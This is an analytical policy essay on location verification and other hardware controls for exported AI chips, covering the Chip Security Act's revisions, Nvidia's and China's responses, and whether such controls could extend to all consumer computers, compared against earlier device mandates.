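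The risk to security distinguishes the cases better. Green Dam opened PCs to attack, the British notice threatened an encryption system, and manufacturers could not have removed a permanent government app if it proved unsafe. WAPI became acceptable in phones after China published the cipher, and the Russian apps had no special privileges. Apple is also more sensitive to this risk than some competitors because it sells its phones partly on privacy and controls all their software. Companies that use Google's Android have more freedom to modify it and are used to adding other firms' apps.

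Manufacturers are more likely to apply one country's order worldwide when a single design can serve every market. Making iPhones with two different sockets would have required two sets of parts, and few buyers outside Europe had a reason to object to USB-C. Software is easier to vary by country. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain while keeping it elsewhere, and showed the list of Russian apps only in Russia. Indian phone makers said that preloading the Aadhaar app would have required separate production lines for India and for export. That may be true if the app is installed in the factory, but phones could download it during set-up instead.

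Even a software requirement can keep a product out of a country if the manufacturer will not comply. South Korea used to require every mobile phone to include WIPI, a common platform for running applications, which the iPhone lacked. The government withdrew the requirement in April 2009, and Apple began selling the iPhone there that November.

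## Location checks on exported AI chips

The United States is considering a device mandate for exported products, whereas South Korea's rule applied to phones sold domestically. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI accelerators to China and some other countries. Smugglers have repeatedly got around the restrictions, and officials have no reliable way to tell where a chip is once it is abroad. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have location verification, meaning some method of checking that a chip is where its export licence says it is.

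### How many chips smugglers divert

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who studied location checks with his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

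Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, but the more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give a minimum. Researchers at CNAS and Epoch AI have built statistical models to estimate the rest, but their estimates depend heavily on what share of smuggling goes undetected. If the known schemes had moved 100,000 chips, for example, the total would be 200,000 with half of all smuggling undetected and a million with nine-tenths undetected.

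Some of the known smuggling cases are large. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. At about $37,500 a chip, even a small load can earn a smuggler a good profit.

The supply chain also makes smuggling easier. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, largely out of reach of American police and customs officers. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, relies on trade records, intelligence, tips from industry and occasional checks overseas.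 Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The trackers can expose a smuggling route, but officials have to suspect a shipment before they can plant one. A check built into the chip would cover shipments that nobody suspected.

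### Timing a chip's reply

The leading proposal, ping-based location verification, measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It works in four steps:

1. Each chip holds its own secret key, and the verifier has a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
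4. The server checks the signature with the public key and records how long the round trip took.

The chip's signature on the number identifies the chip. Because the number is new each time, the chip cannot prepare its answer in advance. The time the answer takes to arrive limits how far away the chip can be, since no signal travels faster than light.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its challenge, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A regulator that wanted a limit for any kind of link would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which would put the same chip within 1,500 kilometres. The 7-millisecond limit on sharing flagged television programmes also used reply time to limit distance.

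Replies take longer than the distance alone requires, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply may still come from a nearby chip with a poor connection.

How useful a 10-millisecond reply is depends on where the server is. If the server is in Singapore, the reply rules out mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away, although the chip could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. A server in Hanoi would need a reply in under 2 milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is less than 200 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them.

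*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges ping-based location checks much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify. The server measures the ping's delay itself, whereas satellite positioning requires the regulator to trust the position that the equipment reports. The result still depends on tamper resistance, because a signature identifies a chip only if its key exists nowhere else.

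A ping cannot show who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's customers or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The ping would look the same in both cases. It also doesn't show where the chip was before the check or where it goes afterwards. If a chip does not respond, someone may have smuggled it, but it may also be broken, disconnected or switched off.

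Tech Policy Press also argues that tracking chips in real time is not feasible on a large scale. This objection is weaker against occasional pings, which do not have to follow a chip's movements. The objection about users is harder to answer, because better timing would not address it.

The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for location checks, says the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, without exposing the models, data or computations on it. The group adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect more invasive information about their customers' chips, including temperature and power consumption. But a customer that shares such data with its supplier has not necessarily agreed to share its location with a foreign government.

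### Inspections and company attestations

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared pings with physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and two other kinds of geolocation, one using satellites and the other using the networks a chip connects to. They judged each way of locating chips on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. By their assessment, only physical inspections and pings meet all four criteria. All the others fall short on security, and some on accuracy or verifiability too.

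A cost comparison simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Pings found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This is plausible, since an extra ping costs almost nothing once the system is running, whereas an inspector has to travel to every data centre. The consistency of the result also suggests that the ranking does not depend on one particular choice of figures. But all the scenarios use the same model, and only a trial could show whether its assumptions about costs and smuggling are right.

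Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and that inspections would usefully supplement them, especially for following up. A failed ping gives investigators a reason to visit a particular building, look for the chip and question its owner. Pings are therefore more useful to a small agency, which can send its few inspectors to the sites most likely to have a problem. Location checks would also raise smugglers' costs and might deter some of them, but Feldgoise considers the size of that effect unknowable.

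Inspections are also more useful when the target doesn't expect them. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer without legal training, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't require any to be random or at short notice. Nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones.

A company attestation is a formal statement that all the company's chips are where they should be. It is probably the cheapest check, but the government has to rely on the company's honesty and records. That might be reasonable for a large American cloud provider that runs its own data centre abroad and would risk its licences by lying, but much less so for a little-known reseller with few assets. An attestation alone does not seem to meet CSET's criteria, although versions of the Chip Security Act have allowed it under certain conditions.

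### How Congress loosened the bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Export licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. Commerce would also have had a year to study further controls, including checks on what chips were computing and ways to change how smuggled chips worked, and would then have had to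 require any it found appropriate.

Huizenga drafted a milder version that August as an amendment to the previous year's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) was unfinished, with a bracketed question about what record Commerce was supposed to keep, but it shows how the sponsors' plans were changing. The draft let Commerce accept on-site audits, attestations, pings or another method that established a chip's location with significant confidence. Before accepting attestations, Commerce had to determine that an American company or its subsidiary kept continuous and secure control of the chips. The draft covered only products marketed for AI data centres.

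The August draft also dropped the study of ways to change how smuggled chips work. It said that it did not require Commerce to order a kill switch, a geofence (a function that limits a chip to a certain area) or a location check built into the hardware. This assurance was weaker than a ban because it did not forbid Commerce from ordering them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The table compares the three texts.

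| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the basic requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What the check must do | Verify the chip's location | Permit location verification | Show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern |
| Deadline for studying stronger controls | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| If the study finds suitable controls | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |

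The committee's version requires less information about legitimate owners. A company could comply by showing that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern, without disclosing which data centre it was in. This version also requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives Commerce wide discretion to accept imperfect ones.

The committee's version is stricter about reporting, though. The original bill required a report only when a licence holder obtained credible evidence of a problem, so a company that never looked for problems would have had little to report. Under the committee's text, Commerce must write a rule requiring a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. Companies would have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism before reporting.

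If the bill became law in December 2026, basic checks might not be compulsory until December 2027. Commerce could take until December 2028 to finish its study and another two years to require anything stronger. Rehman assumes that pressure from industry lengthened the deadlines. Huizenga's statement that the bill had benefited from industry feedback and the administration's technical help, quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), gives that some support. But 180 days was also very little time to write a rule and make every exported chip comply with it.

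Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said that if America exported advanced chips, it needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military. The sponsors also presented location checks as a way to export more. The original bill suggests that the checks could allow more flexible export controls and larger, faster shipments to friendly countries, but it does not guarantee these changes. Commerce would only have to report to Congress annually for a few years on any changes it recommended.

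### What Nvidia says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association said in March 2026, the month of the committee vote, that it doubted tracking was feasible. The think tanks that have studied location checks are more optimistic. IAPS found that a software-only version seemed feasible and relatively cheap. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in use within about a year, the most time the committee's text allows.

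Both sides could be right, because they may mean different things by "feasible". Getting honest customers' chips to answer a server is fairly easy. It is harder to build a check that still works when the owner bought the chip from a smuggler and wants to hide it, which is the case the bill is meant to address.

Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue. In August 2025 it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post attacking government controls in hardware generally. The post says a built-in way to disable chips remotely would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and cites the Clipper chip as proof that such schemes fail.

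These are good arguments against a kill switch. They apply less well to a ping, which measures a delay and doesn't need the ability to turn a chip off. The comparison with Clipper is also loose, since the government's key could decrypt conversations, while a ping reveals roughly where a chip is. But Nvidia had reason to worry about a kill switch, because when it published the post, the only version of the bill that members had introduced would have had the Commerce Department study ways to change how smuggled chips worked.

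Nvidia does accept monitoring software that customers choose and control. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers track their chips' performance across several data centres. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia can therefore collect location information from willing customers, but a customer who wants to hide a chip can presumably decline to use the software.

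In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives privately responded to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this" but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. As a cosponsor, Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but his account is believable because a company can think a requirement technically possible and still oppose it over the cost or the effect on foreign customers.

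Nvidia had not adopted such checks voluntarily, and Foster did not ask why. He told the magazine that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

### China's summons over the H20

Nvidia had recent reason to worry about foreign customers. In late July 2025, days before the company published its post, China's internet regulator summoned it to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a weaker accelerator designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. No law required such functions, and Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor.

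Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few that autumn. Suspicion about tracking was probably only part of the reason. Washington had stopped H20 sales in April and let them resume in July, so Chinese buyers already had cause to doubt that the supply was reliable. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and could use the security allegation as a convenient argument for that.

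The H20 case partly supports the warning about foreign buyers that helped defeat key escrow, because it shows that a foreign government can use even a proposed control against an American product. It does not show that customers elsewhere would refuse chips with a location check. A buyer in the Gulf or South-East Asia might accept one in return for a quicker export licence, especially if no other company could supply chips as good.

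*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the question of whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology. The answer probably depends on how much buyers can verify for themselves. If outside experts could inspect the location software, buyers would not have to take Nvidia's word that it only checked location.

### The 2027 defence bill

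The sponsors' best chance of passing the Chip Security Act was to attach it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it, along with two other measures on exports to China. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

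Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies were lobbying the Trump administration in September to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions. These included the AI Overwatch Act, which would cost the companies sales by blocking exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and others of similar power for at least 18 months. A location check would add costs but still allow lawful sales, so the companies had less reason to oppose it.

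On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills in the defense bill and needed only Scott's approval, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

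House Republicans published the text of the defence bill on 8 December. It would cap total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (*В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай*, 2026). Commerce would also have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies based in China, Russia, Iran and other countries of concern. RIA Novosti does not mention location checks, so there is better evidence that the leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act than there is of the wording they settled on. The bill still needed the approval of both chambers and the president's signature.

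## Extending controls from AI chips to all computers

A location check can show roughly where a chip is, but not what its owner is doing with it. Researchers have therefore proposed other hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions in or on a chip that report on or limit its use. The main ones are meters that count calculations, licences that expire and signed reports of the work a chip has done. Nearly all the proposals cover only AI accelerators. Universal compute controls would put such mechanisms in every computing device, including laptops and phones. Hardly anyone proposes that today, but some supporters of accelerator controls warn that ordinary computers may one day be powerful enough to train dangerous AI.

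### Meters, licences and signed reports

Developers generally get a more capable AI model by spending more arithmetic operations on training it, so a count of operations is a rough guide to what they are building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to put a meter in a chip:

- Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip works. A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half of one per cent of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100 accelerator.
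- Seal a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof case with the accelerator, where it can watch everything that goes in and out.
- Use the performance counters that the H100 already has. This is the cheapest option, but the counters are there for debugging, and an owner can reach them through the firmware.

A meter only counts. Offline licensing would turn the count into a limit, in roughly these steps:

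1. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number, together with an allowance of operations.
3. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot use an old licence again.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

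In one version, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the chip would not have to stay online, because it can check a licence by itself and somebody can deliver the next one by hand. CNAS adds that regular renewal would force owners to keep their chips' security up to date.

With workload attestation, a chip would use a secret key to sign a report about its work, for example that a training run stayed below a certain size. A regulator could check the signature without seeing the model or the data. These reports would not limit what the chip can do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining them with licences in one guarantee processor, whose design anyone could inspect.

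Ansari puts metering, hardware-enforced licences and workload reports in the research and development category, which covers plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. Some of the parts already exist. Intel sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, and the H100 can prove which firmware it is running. But the H100's secure mode covers one chip at a time, while developers train leading models on hundreds or thousands of chips. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

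Cruder methods work now. Cloud companies keep billing records, and inspectors can visit data centres. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, at least when the customer is not trying to hide it. All these methods depend on a data centre or a cloud company. To find out what someone was doing on a home computer, a government would need a mechanism inside the computer itself.

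### Which computers the proposals would cover

CNAS writes only about data-centre hardware. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that hardware report its computation to an international agency, and would place the obligation on makers of AI hardware. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also favour a narrow focus, and note that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2023. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, advise governments to exclude small-scale computing altogether.

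Even a plan to halt progress towards superintelligence would not restrict home computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

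The hardest case is the gaming graphics card, which can be nearly as good at AI as a data-centre chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would probably exempt it. They argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a company buying huge numbers of gaming cards, and that nobody could recall the cards already in people's homes. But they suggest a small tax on generality to encourage manufacturers to make consumer chips more like video game consoles, which can't easily run arbitrary software.

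The argument for extending controls beyond AI chips is that developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today, the most their proposed treaty would allow, would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and nobody would need approval to train it. Eventually, widespread consumer computers would be dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They would instead restrict research that makes AI more efficient, which is also a serious loss of freedom.

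Aarne and Petrie expect advances in efficiency to matter less, because whoever has the most computing power benefits from them too. The leading developers would stay ahead and could use their models to defend against weaker ones. A lead in computing power may help defenders find software flaws first, but it is less reassuring if a weaker model can help someone make a biological weapon.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* comes closest to proposing universal controls. Its Plan A would have the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, reports its estimate that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. Plan A would leave consumer devices alone unless their production was heading for about twice the current level, which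 at present growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. Governments might then cap sales through tradable permits, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI, or both.

That trigger is based on the number of devices and does not account for efficiency. If the factor of three held, the share of today's devices needed to match a current leading model would fall to about 0.1 per cent in four years, even if production stayed flat. Linking those devices would still be difficult. The largest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading runs, and it used AI chips.

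It is also unclear how a consumer chip could be designed not to train AI. Readers of Astral Codex Ten objected that graphics and AI both depend on linear algebra, so a chip that was bad at one might be bad at the other. Nvidia tried a simpler restriction for commercial reasons in 2021, designing a gaming card to slow down when it detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.

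### The case for computers that run anything

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain made the best-known case for open computers in *The Future of the Internet and How to Stop It* (2008). He valued "generativity", a system's capacity to produce unexpected things because anyone can contribute to it. Personal computers were generative because people could write new kinds of software for them without asking the maker. He contrasted them with "tethered appliances", which the seller can still change after the sale. Courts and governments can therefore order the seller to change devices already in people's homes. In 2006, for example, a Texas court hearing a patent dispute ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off recording in most of the video recorders its customers already had. An appeals court put the order on hold.

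An expiring licence would tether a computer in the same way. Zittrain recognised that openness also lets in viruses, and he worried that frightened users would give it up. One remedy he discussed was dividing a computer into a protected part for trusted software and an open part for experiments.

In a 2011 talk, Cory Doctorow predicted that copyright would be only the first of many reasons to restrict computers. He accepted that some of the later fears might be reasonable but objected to restricting computers in response, because a computer that can hide a program from its owner can also hide a malicious one. In 2005, Sony had sold music CDs that secretly installed copy protection on customers' computers, and virus writers soon used that software to hide their own programs.

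Astral Codex Ten replies that Plan A's main rules resemble those for prescription drugs such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections and most other people are unaffected. The comparison is fair for accelerators, which cost tens of thousands of dollars and sit in data centres, but not for the redesign of consumer chips, which would change what people could do with machines they owned. Zittrain's and Doctorow's objections grow stronger as the controls spread from accelerators to ordinary computers.

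### The earlier controls side by side

The table compares the main earlier cases.

| Control | Legal basis | Firms to bind | Main beneficiary | Do users notice? | General-purpose computers | Adopted / shipped / worked / lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-chip | Statute | Television makers | Parents | Only if they turn it on | Only with a TV tuner and large monitor | Yes / yes / little / yes |
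| Clipper chip | Voluntary standard, export rules | Makers of encryption products | Police | Yes, through price and publicity | Other encryption left free | As a voluntary standard / barely / no / no |
| CALEA wiretaps | Statute | Phone and broadband carriers | Police | No | Exempt | Yes / yes / yes, except against encryption / yes |
| Printer dots | No known law | One association at first | Police | Rarely | Unaffected | By agreement / yes / in some cases / yes |
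| Banknote detectors | Agreements | A few hardware and software makers | Central banks | Rarely | Only in some commercial programs | By agreement / yes / unknown / yes |
| Gun-part blocking | Conditional state statutes | All 3D printer makers | The public | Probably | Might limit design software | Conditionally / not yet / – / too early |
| Serial copy control | Statute | Digital recorder makers | Record companies | When copying a copy | Exempt | Yes / yes / until computers took over / on paper |
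| Hollings bill | Failed bill | All makers of digital devices | Copyright owners | Yes | Covered | No / no / – / – |
| Broadcast flag | FCC rule without authority | Makers of digital TV receivers | Studios | When copying | Tuner cards covered | Yes / struck down first / – / no |
| Router radio lock | FCC rule | Makers of 5 GHz Wi-Fi equipment | Radar users | If they replace firmware | Covered, but only the radio | Yes / yes / unknown / yes |
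| Seat-belt interlock | Federal safety standard | Carmakers | People in the car | At every start | Unaffected | Yes / yes / at first / no |
| Drunk-driver detector | Statute, no rule yet | Carmakers | Everyone on the road | When it stops them | Unaffected | By Congress / no / – / undecided |
| Phone theft lock | State statutes | Phone makers | The owner | At set-up | Phones, for one function | Yes / yes / probably / yes |
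| Age signal | State statutes | Operating system providers | Children | At set-up | Covered, some open-source exemptions | Yes / from 2027 / – / too early |
| WAPI | Chinese order | All makers of Wi-Fi equipment | Chinese firms | Hardly | Laptops covered | Suspended / later, in phones / little / in phones |
| Green Dam | Chinese order | All PC makers | Parents and censors | Yes | Every new PC | Yes / by some makers / doubtful / only in public places |
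| Sanchar Saathi | Indian order | All phone makers | Owners and police | Yes | Every new phone | For five days / no / – / no |
| British notice | Statute | Apple | Police | They lost a privacy setting | Apple's cloud accounts | Yes / setting withdrawn / partly / in dispute |

No lasting mandate governs everything an ordinary computer does. The Hollings bill and Green Dam, which covered whole computers, both failed. But serial copy control exempted computers, so it became irrelevant once people kept their music on them. Controls on accelerators could fail in the same way if AI developers learned to do without accelerators.

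The evidence comes from only 18 publicly known cases, most of them American. Printer dots were in use for more than a decade before the public heard of them, so the sample may be missing other controls that worked in secret, as well as requests that companies refused in private. The cases can suggest what helps a control survive, but they are not enough to estimate a new control's chances.

### Six explanations for survival

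Clear statutory authority helped CALEA in court, and the lack of it led a court to strike down the broadcast flag. Yet printer dots, which have no known law behind them, have lasted longer than any mandate in the table, so authority seems to matter most when someone sues. American export law gives officials an obvious way to attach conditions to accelerators sold abroad, and the Chip Security Act would add a specific duty. Controls on every laptop sold at home would need a new statute. The FCC approves almost all computers, but given the broadcast flag ruling, it probably lacks authority over calculations that have nothing to do with radio. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes how the FBI tried in 2016 to make Apple help it get into a suspect's iPhone. The FBI then paid someone else to break in, so no court settled whether the government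 could compel a company in this way.

A government can bargain with every supplier when there are only a few, as the central banks did with copier makers. But a single supplier can also be hard to compel. Britain had to deal only with Apple, which withdrew its encryption setting and went to court. Nvidia could resist controls on accelerators in a similar way. Covering all processors would add Intel, Apple, Qualcomm and many smaller designers, as well as the companies and volunteers who write firmware and operating systems. The number of factories would grow much less, because the fastest phone and laptop processors come from the same few advanced plants as accelerators. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen such plants in 2023. A factory could refuse to make a processor without a meter, but it could not repair the firmware or help a customer whose computer had wrongly stopped.

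Controls that people rarely notice, such as wiretap functions and printer dots, have lasted. So has the theft lock, although every buyer sees it during set-up. A meter that only counted might attract as little attention as the dots, but users would notice a licence if a renewal failed. Data-centre staff could plan for that, but a family might find that a laptop left in a drawer for a year no longer worked. Nvidia lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the equipment that uses its processors, and a failed renewal there could be dangerous.

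The theft lock probably survives because it protects the owner. But owners may still reject a protective control if it annoys them every day. The seat-belt interlock protected drivers' lives, yet drivers disconnected it and Congress banned the requirement. The owner of an AI chip could benefit from controls. CNAS wants chips with approved security features to be exempt from new export restrictions, and O'Gara and colleagues say companies could prove they had not passed chips to forbidden buyers. A laptop owner would get only a tiny improvement in everyone's safety, and would keep nearly all of it after disabling the control. Nvidia rejects the comparison with phone locks because the phone's user controls those and can turn them off.

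A control is easier to build when its task is narrow and checkable. Banknote detectors look for a known mark, while gun detectors must classify a shape. But a narrow task is not enough to save a control. The broadcast flag rule failed even though receivers could read the flag easily. Counting operations is also a narrow task, but the count does not show whether a model is dangerous. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins better than people can, took about a hundredth as many operations as GPT-4, according to Heim and colleagues. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous specialised model would also catch many harmless ones.

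Developers could also split up a large job. Ansari describes an analysis in which someone disguises the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. In a data centre, an inspector could compare the meters with other records. If the work were spread over thousands of homes, each meter would show only a small job. The authorities would have to collect reports from everyone's computers to find the large job, and that reporting would be close to the spyware Doctorow described.

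Trade conflict helped to defeat WAPI in 2004, although the standard later returned in phones. AI chips are already causing similar conflict. China summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking before any law required chips to be tracked, and Nvidia published its denial in both Chinese and English, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Controls on all processors would extend the conflict to every country that buys computers. A government that disliked American control over its data centres would object much more strongly to American licences in its hospitals and ministries, and would have a strong reason to fund its own processors.

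Accelerators therefore meet some of these conditions, and ordinary computers do worse on nearly all of them. The main exception is that ordinary computers also rely on chips from a small number of advanced factories.

### Danger, concentration and a treaty

Supporters of chip controls can reply that none of the earlier mandates dealt with a comparable danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If most voters came to agree, they might tolerate controls that they would reject if the aim were to protect copyright, and no case in the table rules that out. But a control may not work even when the danger is serious, as the long wait for an accurate drunk-driver sensor shows.

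The new chips might also come too late. Astral Codex Ten says that in Plan A's scenario, governments ignore the idea until 2028 or 2029, when the danger is obvious. If development started only then, the new chips would not be widespread until about 2034 at the earliest. Ansari thinks chip-making could by then have spread to too many countries for a few governments to impose a design. Estimates for when that change would occur range from about 2032 to 2036. Ansari therefore wants governments to fund research now, but warns them not to mandate mechanisms that do not yet exist.

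We can expect more from accelerator controls than from the Clipper chip because the accelerator supply chain is concentrated, whereas the Clipper chip had to compete with software anyone could copy. But this doesn't justify extending the controls to all computers. As long as leading models need thousands of specialised chips, governments can concentrate on those chips, and may not have to build anything into them. Astral Codex Ten reports that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring companies that sold certain chips to China to identify their customers, certify the customers' physical security and have an outside laboratory test the chips' performance. Because these rules rely on paperwork and testing, they don't have to wait for chips with built-in controls to replace those already in use, many of which will run for years.

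A treaty could do most to reduce the trade conflict. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every accelerator, and the accelerator would lock if the two processors disagreed. If one bloc tried to use a secret backdoor in its own processor, the other bloc's processor would block it. Outside experts would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

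Testing a sample by taking it apart is manageable for accelerators but much harder for consumer devices. Manufacturers sell more than a billion smartphones a year, so testing one in a thousand would mean taking apart over a million phones. Plan A's inspectors would have an easier job. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan aims to keep at least 98.5 per cent of China's AI chips in sites that American auditors can visit, with a similar arrangement for American chips.

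Negotiations could also take too long. Bernabei and colleagues note that the United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, eleven years before the International Atomic Energy Agency began. Even a quick agreement would bind governments and manufacturers but give laptop owners no personal reason to leave their meters working.
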